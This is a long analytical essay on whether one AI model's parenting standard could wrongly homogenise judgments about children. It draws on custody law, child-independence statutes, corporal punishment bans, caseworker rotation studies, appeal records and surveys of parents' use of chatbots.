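Family courts faced this problem long before there were chatbots. When separated parents can't agree on where a child should live, American judges ask which arrangement is in "the best interests of the child". The legal scholar Mnookin (1975) argued in *Child-Custody Adjudication* that this standard is indeterminate, meaning that it often doesn't give a single answer, however careful the judge is.

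Mnookin treated the judge's task as a problem of rational choice. The judge lists the possible outcomes of each arrangement, estimates the probability of each, and assigns each a utility, a number for how good it would be for this child. The best arrangement is the one with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = sum over outcomes of (probability × utility)

He argues that judges lack both of the numbers in the brackets. They lack the probabilities because psychological theories don't give confident predictions about how a child will fare in the long run with one parent rather than the other. Even with accurate predictions, they would lack the utilities, because people don't agree on what is good for a child. A judge may have to choose, for instance, between a relaxed home and one with more discipline and better marks.

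Nearly forty years later, Mnookin (2014) stood by both arguments in *Child Custody Revisited* and noted that no contributor to a symposium on his article had disputed either. Many states had by then given judges lists of factors to consider, but the lists covered almost everything that might affect a child, and many of the factors were subjective. He thought that such an open standard encourages judges to follow their gut feelings about the parents and risks different outcomes for similar families.

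In *Gender Politics and Child Custody*, Scott and Emery try to explain why the standard has lasted despite its weaknesses. According to Mnookin, they suggest that mental-health professionals hide those weaknesses behind an illusion of scientific expertise. A chatbot could have a similar effect if it answers a question about values as confidently as one about vaccine dates.

One model could remove the inconsistency, but it would not supply the missing numbers, because nobody can predict what a year of walking will do for a particular boy. Consistent treatment would apply one team's view of independence to everyone.

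### Harms that nearly everyone condemns

Mnookin himself recognized one limit to indeterminacy, which is that some cases are easy because people agree about "what is very bad". If one home exposes a child to a substantial and immediate risk of serious harm, especially irreversible harm, and another doesn't, a judge can choose between them without a long-term forecast. The dangerous home scores lower under any values that people seriously hold, even if they disagree about the exact utilities.

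It makes sense to call a parenting standard mistaken when strict and lenient parents alike would reject it, as they would if a model treated starving a child as a matter of family preference.

But a protective judgment can be right about the danger while the response remains open to dispute. Mnookin points out that in neglect cases the child's home is typically far from ideal, but placing the child with an unfamiliar foster family can also carry serious risks. People who all condemn what a father did may still disagree about whether the agency should offer him help, supervise him or take the child away.

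### What the state may not standardise

Mnookin started from family autonomy, the assumption that families should have power over children unless the government can justify stepping in. He contrasted it with state paternalism, which starts from the state's responsibility, and with an agnostic approach that takes each issue on its merits. He cited the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) to support family autonomy.

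In 1922, Oregon's voters approved a law that required most children between eight and sixteen to attend public schools. Parents who disobeyed risked a fine of up to $100, up to thirty days in jail, or both. A Catholic order that ran private schools and a private military academy sued before the law took effect. In *Pierce*, the Court ruled that the law unreasonably interfered with parents' liberty to direct their children's upbringing, and that a state has no general power to "standardize its children by forcing them to accept instruction from public teachers only". Nobody in the case questioned the state's power to inspect schools, make children attend one or require certain subjects. *Pierce* therefore allows a state to set a common minimum for education, but not to require that all children get it from a single supplier.

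*Troxel v. Granville* (2000) applied the same principle to a judge's view of what is good for a child. Two grandparents wanted more time with their granddaughters than the girls' mother would allow. As Mnookin summarises the ruling, the Court found unconstitutional a Washington state law that let any third party ask a court for visits over the parents' objection. Buss (2014), in *An Off-Label Use of Parental Rights?*, describes the parental-rights cases as an unanticipated antidote to the problem Mnookin diagnosed. If nobody can show which choice is best for a child, a court can still decide the case by following a rule that the parent's choice normally stands.

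The tradition has some influence outside the United States. The British case digest *Pierce v Society of Sisters* records that the UK Supreme Court cited the decision in 2016, in a case about a Scottish law that assigned every child a named person to monitor their needs.

These American rulings restrain governments, so a private developer that calls the walk neglect violates nobody's constitutional rights. The mother can also close the app, whereas an Oregon parent faced jail. *Pierce* might even help a developer, because the plaintiffs were corporations and the Court protected their business from a state that wanted to replace them.

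The state can still become involved in two ways. A legislature can limit a product by law. California's governor signed 13 laws on children and technology in September 2026, and they include limits on how long children may talk to chatbots, according to Wiener (2026) in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*. Parents can challenge a statutory time limit in court, while their only recourse against a company's own limit is to complain or leave. A child-protection agency could also adopt a model's verdicts, and its decisions would then be government action no matter who built the model.

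In *Pierce*, the Society's lawyers described private schools as laboratories where educators had worked out new methods. The critics make a similar point about learning from families who do things differently. The argument also applies to private companies, since it holds whether a law or a popular chatbot leads those families to stop.

### The child's own claims

*Pierce* and *Troxel* concern what adults may decide. The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children their own rights, including rights to protection from violence, to privacy and to have their views heard. Under the Convention, a father's sincere belief that he should read his fifteen-year-old's messages doesn't settle the matter, and neither does a mother's wish to drive a son who would like to walk.

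On some subjects the Convention leaves no room for families to differ. The UN committee overseeing it defines corporal punishment as the use of physical force to cause any degree of pain or discomfort, "however light", according to WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026). A report by the Global Initiative to End All Corporal Punishment of Children cites the committee's 2006 statement that countries have an "immediate and unqualified obligation" to eliminate it. The argument is based on dignity and physical integrity, so a light smack would violate the right as the committee understands it even if a study found that it did no lasting harm.

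The Convention is also an agreement among states, so it doesn't bind a developer directly, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. It makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in decisions about children, so Mnookin's problem returns wherever its more specific rights give no answer. For instance, it recognises a child's rights to play and to protection but sets no age for walking to school.

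### Thirteen states on unsupervised children

Most American neglect laws don't state a threshold for supervision. Let Grow, a nonprofit that promotes childhood independence, surveyed the laws of all 50 states, and its president described the results in Reason's *Murky Laws Make It Too Easy To Label Good Parents 'Neglectful'*. A large majority of the laws forbid parents to deprive a child of "supervision" or "proper care" but don't explain those terms. Others forbid exposing a child to "risk" but don't specify how much.

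By Let Grow's own count, Utah passed the first law protecting children's ordinary independence in 2018, and Kansas passed the thirteenth in April 2026. The count appears in EIN Presswire's *Kansas Enacts Law Clarifying Childhood Independence Is Not Neglect* (2026), which lists further bills in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Vermont.

Indiana's version took effect on 1 July 2026. According to WVPE's *Law lets kids do age-appropriate things without supervision* (2026), legislators had heard from a parent whom child-welfare officials investigated after four siblings, aged seven to ten, cycled to a park, played for hours and then spent an hour at home alone. The state can no longer treat a child as needing its services solely because the child walks, cycles, plays outdoors, stays at home or waits in a parked vehicle without direct supervision. This protection does not apply if the parent recklessly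 endangers the child, given the child's maturity, condition and ability.

The bill passed 93–0 and 48–0, as WBOI's *Indiana Senate sends ‘Let Kids Be Kids’ child supervision bill to governor* (2026) reported. Its Senate sponsor, Cyndi Carrasco, made a case for it that had all three parts of a standard. She made a factual claim, that research links independence with better decision-making and engagement at school. She defended a threshold, recklessness, as clearer than the vague law it replaced. She also expressed a value, that it is preferable for children to have childhoods like her own generation's. Research could undermine the factual claim, for example by showing that parents give more freedom to children who are already confident, but it couldn't show that her preference for that kind of childhood is wrong.

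The U.S. House of Representatives' *Promoting Childhood Independence and Resilience Act of 2026* (2026), a federal bill introduced in May 2026, has a different threshold, an "unreasonable disregard of a foreseeable risk of serious harm". Its list of overzealous cases includes a North Carolina couple whose seven-year-old died when a driver hit him on his way home from a grocery shop. Prosecutors charged both parents with involuntary manslaughter. The bill's sponsors see overreach, but someone else could cite the same death as a reason for stricter supervision. One death is not enough to establish how common such accidents are or how many are too many.

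The state laws make one kind of mistake easy to identify. If the invented update told a mother in Indiana that the walk alone is legally neglect, a lawyer could refute the claim by reading her the statute. The same claim would be harder to refute in a state whose law refers only to "proper care". Models that blur the customs of different countries may also miss differences between neighbouring states.

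### Seventy countries on physical punishment

According to the campaign group End Corporal Punishment, 70 states prohibit all physical punishment of children, including at home, and 25 more have committed to a full ban. The other 105 have made no such commitment. Only 15 percent of the world's children live under a full ban.

The United States is relatively permissive. End Corporal Punishment's *Country Report for the USA* describes physical punishment at home as lawful in every state, and NPR's *15 states have laws that allow corporal punishment in schools* (2026) found that 15 states also permit it at school. A chatbot that applied one rule on smacking everywhere would either contradict the law in some countries or be stricter than the law in others.

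Le News' *Switzerland enshrines children's right to a violence-free upbringing* (2026) describes a 2016 meta-analysis covering more than 160,000 children. It linked physical punishment to 13 of the 17 bad outcomes examined, including aggression and mental-health problems, and found no evidence of lasting improvement in behaviour. These are associations, and difficult behaviour may lead to more smacking as well as result from it. Still, a father who believes that smacking will improve his son's behaviour in the long run is probably making a factual mistake. If he believes instead that a parent is entitled to smack, the meta-analysis can't show that he is mistaken, because that belief isn't a prediction about outcomes.

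Bans on physical punishment also differ in what they do. Switzerland's, in force since July 2026, creates no new crimes but declares physical punishment incompatible with good parenting. Critics objected that parenting is a private matter. France passed a ban in 2019, yet some 37 percent of about 1,000 French parents surveyed admitted using physical force on their children in the past year, according to krone.at's *Viele Franzosen prügeln ihre Kinder noch immer*. A developer that based its French standard on the law would therefore give different advice from one that based it on what many French parents do.

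Someone who cares about children's freedom and bodily safety can consistently support both independence laws, which give parents more discretion, and smacking bans, which give them less. A developer therefore can't derive its standard from a general preference for trusting parents or overruling them, and has to take a position on each subject.

### What outcome data can correct

Outcome data can correct the factual part of a standard, such as claims about injury rates, the effects of smacking or whether independence makes children more capable. Some past advice on infant care was factually wrong.

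Data can also show that a threshold is inconsistent, though not whether a given risk is too high. If a model accepts a car journey with a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious injury but condemns a walk with a 1 in 50,000 chance, the amount of risk can't be the reason. There may be another reason, such as a parent's presence in the car, but the developer would have to defend it.

When only advice is at stake, the family can make that choice. A chatbot could tell the mother what is known about the risk on roads like hers and how uncertain the figure is, then let her weigh it, with her son having more say as he grows. Emery and Emery (2014), in *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?*, likewise favour honouring agreements between parents who live apart, because there is no accepted definition of children's best interests.

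When a parenting standard can lead to an investigation, families can't each set their own threshold, because a violent father would choose one that allowed his violence. Legislators have to choose the threshold in public, and courts have to hear parents who contest how officials apply it. An AI developer has no comparable mandate but still has to choose defaults. It can say which parts of an answer are based on evidence and which are its own choice.

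### Agreement that comes from the model

If a developer defends its standard by pointing out that most parents agree with it, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the parents reached their views independently. Suppose three neighbours tell a mother that a road is more dangerous than she would accept for her child, and each is right about such questions 70 percent of the time. If she started with even odds and they judged independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. If all three repeated the answer of one chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time, the odds are only 0.7/0.3, and the probability is 70 percent, the same as if she had heard from just one of them.

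Agreement about values, by contrast, matters more as consent than as evidence. Parents who share a view of children's independence after hearing arguments for several views have some claim to set a common rule. Their claim is weaker if they share that view because every answer they read presupposed it. Parents also get values from sources such as churches and grandmothers, but a widely used AI model could quickly change views in far more households than any grandmother could.

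A shared model could create the consensus that later seems to confirm its standard. Indiana's law gives parents a defence against criminal neglect charges if they "reasonably believed" that an activity was not dangerous. Jurors are likely to judge what is reasonable partly by what people around them think. If most of those people had heard from a chatbot that letting a child walk alone is neglect, jurors might no longer accept a parent's belief that the walk was safe as reasonable, even though neither the statute nor the accident rate had changed. The set of harms that nearly everyone condemns could grow in the same way.

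Human agreement isn't always independent either. Let Grow helped coordinate the campaigns for the independence laws, so the thirteen similar statutes weren't arrived at separately. But legislators from both parties debated them in public, and most states have not passed one, so anyone can see that the question is still open. Support for a model's standard would be better evidence if it came from parents who don't use the model, or from surveys taken before the model adopted it.

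## Whether caseworkers and courts err independently and get corrected

Critics of a single standard assume that the people who judge families now make different mistakes, and that somebody later corrects many of those mistakes. Records of several hundred thousand American investigations allow a fairly good test of how much caseworkers differ. Evidence on correction is thinner because most of it comes from the few people who contested a decision.

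### Families assigned by rotation

A caseworker who sends many children to foster care may be strict, or may just have had the worst cases. Researchers can tell the difference in Illinois and Michigan because of how local offices there share out the work. Each new report goes to the next caseworker in line, so chance largely decides whether a family gets a strict or a lenient one. Researchers leave out most cases that are assigned differently. Sexual abuse reports, for example, tend to go to specialists or more experienced staff, and a new report about a family often goes back to the caseworker who already knows it.

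For each child, they measure the assigned caseworker's strictness by the share of that person's other cases that ended in removal, compared with colleagues covering the same area. They check that strict and lenient caseworkers started with similar families, then compare how the children fared years later. The effect of removal is one difference divided by another:

effect of removal = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in removal rate

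Suppose strict caseworkers remove 6 children in every 100 and lenient ones remove 2. Years later, 17.4 percent of the children seen by strict caseworkers have appeared in juvenile court, against 17.0 percent of those seen by lenient ones. Because the two groups of families were alike at the start, the gap of 0.4 percentage points must come from the 4 children in 100 whom only the strict caseworkers removed. Removal therefore raised those children's chance of a court appearance by 0.4/4 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

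The result applies only to these marginal cases, on which caseworkers disagree, and not to children whom every caseworker or no caseworker would remove. The method also assumes that a caseworker affects a child's future only through the decision to remove. If strict caseworkers also frightened the families they left alone, the method would wrongly count that harm as an effect of foster care.

### Strict and lenient caseworkers

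Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Discrimination in Child Protection*, studied 217,704 Michigan investigations by 699 caseworkers. About 3.4 percent ended in foster care. Among caseworkers who could have been assigned the same family, they estimated that removal rates differed by 7 percentage points between the most lenient and the strictest, twice the average rate. Some of that gap is chance, since a caseworker with about 300 cases may happen to get more serious ones. The paper estimates that each extra point of measured strictness raised a child's chance of removal by only 0.54 to 0.59 points, which suggests a real gap nearer 4 points, still larger than the average rate.

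Less extreme caseworkers differ a good deal too. *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) also used Michigan records, in which the average removal rate was about 3 percent. Caseworkers at the 10th percentile of strictness removed children at a rate 2.1 percentage points below the local average, and those at the 90th percentile at a rate 2.4 points above it. *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) found that moving from a caseworker at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the share of Chicago-area children who ever entered foster care in the 1990s from 25 to 31 percent.

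Michigan's caseworkers all fill in the same 22-question risk form, but both Michigan papers cite fieldwork showing that caseworkers often adjust their answers to fit a view they have already formed. A single written standard evidently still allows much variety when many people apply it.

However, differences in strictness are weaker evidence for the critics than they seem. Suppose all caseworkers ranked families in the same order of danger and differed only in where they drew the line. A strict caseworker would then also remove every child whom a lenient one wrongly removed, so a second opinion from a stricter colleague would never correct a wrongful removal. The critics' argument depends on caseworkers ranking families differently, which Sibony and Sunstein call pattern noise.

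The rotation studies provide less evidence about whether caseworkers rank families' risk differently. Doyle assumes a common ranking to interpret his results, while Gross and Baron consider that assumption unrealistic in most settings and use a looser one. Doyle does cite an experiment in which caseworkers applied Utah's risk scales to fictional cases, and the reliability between raters ranged from 57 to 81 percent. Caseworkers therefore seem to disagree about particular families as well as about the threshold for removal, but removal rates alone don't show the size of each kind of disagreement.

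### Harm in Illinois, benefit in Michigan

Doyle linked Illinois investigations to later court, birth and wage records. Most of the children were between 5 and 15 when the agency investigated, and all had been receiving Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Among marginal cases, removal raised the share who came before the juvenile court by an estimated 35 percentage points; the average for the whole sample was 17 percent. In these cases, removal also raised girls' rate of teenage motherhood by an estimated 29 percentage points and reduced earnings in early adulthood by about $1,300 a quarter.

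These estimates are very large and very imprecise. The juvenile court estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the data are compatible with effects from about 8 to 62 points. The estimate for teenage motherhood is only marginally significant. Doyle urged caution and concluded only that large benefits from foster care are unlikely for children about whom caseworkers disagree.

Gross and Baron used the same method on 242,233 investigations of Michigan schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016, and found the opposite. In marginal cases, removal reduced the chance that someone would report the child as a victim again by about 13 percentage points, from 25.5 percent. It also added the equivalent of ten days of school attendance a year and raised maths scores by 0.36 standard deviations, although the maths result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Juvenile court cases appeared to fall,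 but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

The gains in Michigan appeared several years after removal, when most of the children were living with their parents again. Foster care lasted 19 months on average, during which parents could get drug treatment, counselling or parenting classes. A judge had to agree that the home was safe before the child returned. Gross and Baron infer that the parents had improved. They also found that adults who had maltreated one child were less likely to maltreat any child later if the first child had entered foster care.

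Gross and Baron think Illinois differed mainly because its foster care was worse. No other state kept children in care for as long in those years, and only two moved them between foster homes more often. Foster care across the country may also have improved by the time of the Michigan study, with shorter stays and more placements with relatives. They found less evidence that the two states' marginal children were different to begin with. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Doyle followed some of his sample into adult jobs and Gross and Baron mostly looked at safety and schooling.

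If both studies are roughly right, caseworkers who placed a marginal child in foster care made the worse decision in Illinois in the 1990s and the better one in Michigan two decades later. The right threshold for removal depended on what foster care in each state would do for the child. A single national threshold would have been wrong in at least one of the two states, even if everyone had applied it perfectly.

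### What disagreement makes measurable

Neither study would have been possible if all caseworkers had made the same decisions. Strict and lenient caseworkers would have had equal removal rates, so the formula would have divided by zero. Children in foster care would still have differed from children at home, but mostly because the foster children came from more dangerous homes.

This is a concrete example of the critics' argument about learning. Because officials disagreed and chance determined which of them saw each family, their decisions produced evidence about a hard question that no single official could have answered from experience. Nobody had to design an experiment that denied children protection.

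Besides disagreement among caseworkers, researchers needed cases assigned by rotation, years of records, and permission to link agency files with files from schools, courts or employers. Doyle published in 2007 on investigations that began in 1990, so most of the children had grown up before anyone knew the result. The caseworkers could not have learned it themselves, because each saw only their own cases and rarely found out what happened to the children afterward.

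Uniform rules still allow some measurement. If an agency removed every child who scored above a fixed number on a risk form, researchers could compare children just above the line with children just below it, who would be nearly alike. They would learn whether the line was in the right place, but little about a much stricter or more lenient rule. An agency could also vary its rule deliberately. Caseworkers' decisions already vary, and children bear the consequences even if nobody studies the variation.

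### A mistake that caseworkers share

Baron and colleagues also used variation between caseworkers to measure an error that many caseworkers share. They asked whether Black children are more likely than white children to enter foster care when both would face the same danger at home. Researchers can't compare the two groups directly because they can't observe what would have happened at home to a child who was taken away.

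Researchers can get around this by looking at the most lenient caseworkers, who remove almost no one. The children they leave at home are nearly a random sample of those investigated, so the share who face a new investigation within six months is close to the average risk for the whole group. Baron and colleagues extended the trend across caseworkers to a hypothetical one who removes no children, and estimated that risk at 17.7 percent for white children and 15.4 percent for Black children.

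Black children were slightly less likely than white children to face a new investigation, yet 4.3 percent of them entered foster care, compared with 3.1 percent of white children. Adjusting for risk widened the gap from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, so Black children were about 50 percent more likely to be removed than white children at the same risk.

Nearly all of this gap came from high-risk homes, where about 12 percent of Black children and 6 percent of white children entered foster care. In low-risk homes, the difference was small and not statistically significant. White caseworkers, who made up 86 percent of the total, were responsible for the disparity because they were more lenient with white parents in high-risk homes. Since the Michigan evidence suggests that removal helps children in such homes, Baron and colleagues argue that the system may be failing to protect white children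 in danger, rather than removing too many Black children.

A new investigation is an imperfect sign of danger. If neighbours and doctors report Black families more readily, new investigations exaggerate the risk to Black children, and the true disparity is larger than the estimate. The results were similar when Baron and colleagues counted only confirmed maltreatment or only reports of physical abuse. A rougher calculation with national data also gave a gap of between 0.2 and 1.7 points in the average state.

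Adding more caseworkers would not cancel this error, as it would cancel independent ones, because most new recruits would probably share it. The family can't see the error, because a white caseworker's decision to give one white father the benefit of the doubt may look reasonable on file, and the pattern emerges only over thousands of cases. The shared error that critics fear from a model therefore already exists among hundreds of caseworkers who decide separately.

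### Checks along the way

Screeners and caseworkers usually dismiss a wrong report long before it reaches a judge. In Michigan, screeners close about 40 of every 100 hotline calls. Caseworkers investigate the other 60 and find enough evidence of abuse or neglect in roughly 15, and about 2 of the original 100 calls end in foster care. If a neighbour called the hotline because a chatbot had told her that the eight-year-old's walk was neglect, these checks would help the boy's parents, but they might still face an investigation, which can last 30 days.

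A second person corrects only the mistakes they don't share with the first. Michigan also assigns hotline calls to screeners more or less at random, so Baron and colleagues could examine both screeners' and caseworkers' decisions. Screeners passed on calls about Black children 4.9 percentage points more often than calls about white children at the same risk, whether that risk was low or high. Caseworkers mostly undid this disparity in low-risk cases, where they removed very few children of either race, but widened it in high-risk cases.

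Checks seem to weaken after a caseworker recommends removing a child. According to Baron and colleagues, supervisors and judges in Michigan rarely disagree with the recommendation. That could mean that caseworkers bring only strong cases, or that judges tend to reach the caseworker's conclusion when they rely on the caseworker's account of the evidence. If the second explanation is right, the court hearing adds little independent judgment.

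### Who appeals and how often they win

The best-known reversal rate comes from New York. In December 1989, an anonymous caller reported that a Ms. Valmonte had slapped her daughter's face. According to Quimbee's summary of *Valmonte v. Bane*, investigators decided that she had used excessive corporal punishment and listed her on the state's child abuse register. A family court dismissed the case against her, but the state refused to remove her name, which could keep her from getting work in child care.

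She sued, and in 1994 a federal appeals court ruled that the register created an unacceptable risk of error. According to the Second Circuit's *Nnebe v. Daus* (2019), the deciding factor was that "nearly 75%" of people who tried to have their names removed eventually succeeded.

That figure covers only findings that people appealed, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of all findings were wrong. Suppose a state makes 1,000 findings, 100 people appeal and 75 win. If the reviewers were right every time, at least 75 findings were wrong. The 900 uncontested findings could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 7.5 to 97.5 percent. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests that the true rate is well below 75 percent, but some people with strong cases may give up because they have no lawyer.

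New York's mistakes also had a common source, a rule that allowed a listing on "some credible evidence" even if better evidence pointed the other way. Every caseworker in the state had to apply it, so much of the error came from the rule rather than from individuals. The correction also reached other cases. In *Smith v. Perales*, a New York court ordered the removal of another person's name because the old standard was "no longer viable" after Valmonte's case. Courts can thus correct a shared standard for everyone in a state, as a developer can for its users, but here the ruling came more than four years after the report.

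Illinois had a similar rule and took longer. Its agency kept a computerised register of people named as perpetrators (*Dupuy v. McDonald*, N.D. Ill. 2001). In 1997, a group of parents and people who worked with children sued over how the agency investigated and disclosed allegations. They won an order against the agency, and both sides appealed. The appeals court upheld part of the order and reversed part of it in *Dupuy v. Samuels* (2005). The parties settled this part of the case in March 2007, nearly ten years after it began, with another two years of monitoring.

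Many of the people who contest such findings could lose their jobs over them. According to *Hughes v. Jones*, another case about the Illinois agency, child care workers are entitled to extra procedures because a finding against them can have such severe consequences. A mother who works in a warehouse may suffer less from a listing and have less reason to spend months contesting it. If she doesn't contest it, her case isn't counted in the reversal rate, whether the finding was right or wrong.

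Individual appeals still succeed, but they take persistence. In June 2025, the Illinois Appellate Court upheld a decision to overturn a finding of sexual exploitation against a man (*Wright v. Department of Children and Family Services*, 2025). The agency had refused his request to erase the finding. He then won before a trial judge, but had to defend that ruling when the agency appealed.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

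Some of the most disruptive decisions in Illinois gave parents nothing to appeal. Under what the agency called a safety plan, an investigator could tell a father at the start of an investigation that the agency would take his child into foster care unless he moved out. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Class action challenging unconstitutional DCFS practices concludes after 11 years* estimates that this happened to about 10,000 parents from 1995 onwards. The association supported the parents in court, and its account is sympathetic to them.

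In one reported case, an anonymous caller accused a doctor of a sexual act with a small girl. An investigator arrived that Friday, and the doctor left his home and his eight-year-old daughter. On Monday, the agency let him return during the day under his wife's supervision. A week later, after an interview with the girl and energetic work by his lawyers, the agency declared the accusation unfounded. Most plans of this kind lasted 30 to 60 days, but some lasted more than a year, and most of the parents had no such lawyers.

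A trial judge found that the agency imposed these plans on mere suspicion, that its threats made them involuntary, and that parents had no way to challenge them. The appeals court accepted her account of the facts but ruled that the plans were voluntary, so the parents had no right to a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2008. According to the association, another federal appeals court had already outlawed a similar practice in Pennsylvania. Courts, like caseworkers, can therefore disagree for years, and the ruling that applied to a family depended on where it lived.

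Mistakes in the other direction are even less likely to reach a court. When a screener wrongly closes a call or a caseworker wrongly leaves a child in a violent home, the parents have no reason to complain and the child usually can't. The mistake comes to light only if someone reports the family again. Even then, according to both Michigan studies, the agency often sends the new report to the caseworker who handled the last one. That caseworker knows the family but is also the least likely to bring a fresh view.

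### Cleveland, 1987

Separate officials can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same piece of evidence. In the best-known British example, two paediatricians in Middlesbrough, Marietta Higgs and Geoffrey Wyatt, diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children between January and July 1987, in the county of Cleveland in north-east England. Many of the diagnoses relied partly on reflex anal dilatation, a relaxation of the anal muscles during a physical examination. Two doctors in Leeds had described it in *The Lancet* the year before as a sign of abuse.

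After a diagnosis, social workers applied for emergency orders, magistrates granted them, and many of the children went into hospital wards or foster homes away from their parents. The social workers and magistrates had little to go on except the doctor's reading of a physical sign, so approval by all three gave little more assurance than the doctor's judgment alone.

The local police surgeon, a doctor who examined suspected victims for the police, disagreed with the diagnoses, and the police became reluctant to act on them without other evidence. Parents sought second opinions, and newspapers and a local member of Parliament took up their complaints. Within months, the government set up a public inquiry under the judge Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, which reported in July 1988. It concluded that the sign was grounds for suspicion and further investigation, but was not in itself evidence of abuse.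 It also criticised doctors, police and social workers for failing to work together.

Most of the children had gone home by the time of the report. That doesn't prove their diagnoses were wrong, and the inquiry did not set out to decide which of them had been abused. Some may have returned to danger. Parliament responded with the Children Act 1989, which replaced the emergency orders with shorter ones that parents could challenge within days.

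Cleveland partly supports the critics, because a shared error passed almost unchecked through several supposedly separate decision-makers. But the error did meet resistance, which counts against the critics, because one doctor in the same county read the evidence differently and had the standing to say so. If every examiner in England had already accepted the sign as proof, the parents would have had far more trouble finding a second opinion.

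### After a child's death

A single news story can influence many officials at once. Peter Connelly, a toddler whom the British press called Baby P, died in London in August 2007 after months of abuse, although social workers, doctors and police had all seen him. The public learned the details when the trial ended in November 2008. Cafcass, the body that represents children in England's family courts, counted about 6,500 applications for care orders in the year to March 2009 and about 8,800 the year after. Some of the increase was probably a rebound, since applications had dipped in 2008 when new court procedures and higher fees came in.

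Thresholds in the United States have moved together over longer periods. Doyle describes a foster care population that grew from 100,000 to 600,000 in the 1960s, fell to 200,000 by the end of the 1970s and passed 500,000 by the end of the 1980s, as opinion shifted between protecting children and keeping families together. Real changes in families, drug use and funding must explain part of this, but it is hard to believe that the number of children who needed foster care fell by two-thirds in one decade and more than doubled in the next.

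A surge after a death may be a correction that reaches children whom agencies had wrongly left in danger, in which case many officials had been too lenient before. If the old threshold was about right, many officials became too strict afterwards. Unless the danger to children had changed, a large surge implies that many people were wrong in the same direction at some point.

Even a slight correlation between decisions makes the total number of removals vary much more. Suppose that 100,000 investigations lead to removal 3 percent of the time in a calm year and 4 percent in an anxious one, and that the two kinds of year are equally common. The correlation between any two decisions is then only about 0.0007, too small to notice by comparing two caseworkers. Independent decisions at the same average rate would give about 3,500 removals, with a standard deviation of 58. With the correlation, the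 total is instead about 3,000 in calm years and 4,000 in anxious ones, 500 either side of the average.

### How varied, and how correctable

Caseworkers treat similar families differently, and the chance assignment of a caseworker makes a real difference to whether a child enters foster care. But their errors aren't independent, because caseworkers share a racial disparity, rules of evidence, medical beliefs and reactions to the news. The critics can reasonably claim that one model's errors would be more correlated than caseworkers' errors, which is likely when a single rule reaches everyone overnight, but they can't claim that the correlation among caseworkers' errors is near zero.

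To settle how varied the errors are, researchers would need several caseworkers to judge the same files without seeing each other's answers. The files could come from closed cases that lenient caseworkers handled, because those children mostly stayed at home and their later safety is on record. If each caseworker is wrong with probability p, and a second is wrong with probability c on the files that the first got wrong, the correlation between their errors is

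r = (c − p)/(1 − p).

With p at 10 percent and c at 30 percent, r would be about 0.22. Researchers could give the same files to several chatbots and compare the figures directly. They would have to repeat this in calm years and after a publicised death to capture reactions to the news.

Errors by caseworkers and courts can be corrected mainly when they are formal findings against adults who have the means and a reason to fight them. These adults often win, at least where the rule of evidence is loose, but it can take years, and a parent who wins doesn't recover the time apart from a child. There is no dependable way to correct most other errors, including wrongly closed calls and separations that officials call voluntary.

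Reversal rates among people who appeal don't measure how much the system corrects overall. To measure that, an agency would have to draw a random sample of all its decisions, including closed calls, safety plans and uncontested findings, and have outside reviewers decide them again without knowing the original outcome. It would then report how many decisions the reviewers would change in each direction, how many of those the agency had already corrected on its own, and how long those corrections had taken.

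## Whether families change what they do when the model changes

Mistaken advice from a chatbot affects a family only if a parent asks for advice, believes it and acts differently because of it, whereas a caseworker's mistake can take effect whether or not the parents accept it. A developer can change its model's standard overnight, but researchers have only partly established how much household standards change as a result.

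### What parents ask

Lurie Children's, a Chicago hospital, surveyed 1,004 American parents in April 2026 for *AI and Parenting* and found that 81 percent had used AI for some parenting task. Of those, 43 percent did so weekly and 15 percent daily, or about 35 and 12 percent of all the parents.

Many of these tasks, such as planning a week of dinners without nuts, involve no parenting standard. The uses parents gave included meal planning or grocery lists (49 percent), schoolwork (42 percent) and activities or crafts (37 percent). Health information was the most common, at 53 percent. Another 43 percent mentioned behaviour advice, the category closest to the walk to school, but the published results have no separate figure for supervision. Parents were most hesitant to rely on AI for discipline (50 percent), ahead of health (38 percent) and emotional guidance (37 percent). They therefore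 seem most wary of using AI on a subject where a developer's values matter a great deal, though they may still ask it for advice.

The hospital doesn't explain how it found its respondents, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than most parents. Americans in general are less enthusiastic. In September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 19,398 adults, including people without children, whether it's a good or bad idea for parents to ask AI tools for parenting advice. If its results follow the order of the question, 18 percent called it a good idea, 52 percent called it a bad one, and 29 percent weren't sure. In YouGov's *Parents of children under 18 are more likely to say parents should* (2026), 12 percent of parents had a great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, compared with 4 percent of other adults.

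Chat records give a better idea of what parents type. Yan, in *How do parents use AI?*, searched a public collection of 838,000 ChatGPT conversations and found 117 that were clearly about parenting, roughly one in 7,000. Her count is too low because her first filter looked for English phrases such as "my son". The small share doesn't contradict the hospital's figures, since a parent who has asked about tantrums twice may have had hundreds of conversations about work.

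Almost half of the 117 parents wanted help with writing, such as a note from Santa or a bar mitzvah speech. Most requests for advice had fairly low stakes, and several came from parents who seemed to have already decided. One had apparently settled on a pescetarian diet for a baby and wanted studies showing that it was safe. But a few parents asked ChatGPT to judge them. A mother who had treated her son and daughter unequally asked whether that made her a bad mom, and ChatGPT gave her questions to consider instead of answering. The invented update would replace that kind of reply with a judgment, so it would matter most to parents like her.

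### Whether people act on the answer

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct evidence, a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, who each chose to discuss health, careers or relationships. Eight groups then discussed their chosen subject with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, with the model instructed to be more or less cautious, practical and personalised depending on the group. A ninth group talked with the model about hobbies instead. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal subject reported following the model's advice. Among people with very severe problems, 62 percent did.

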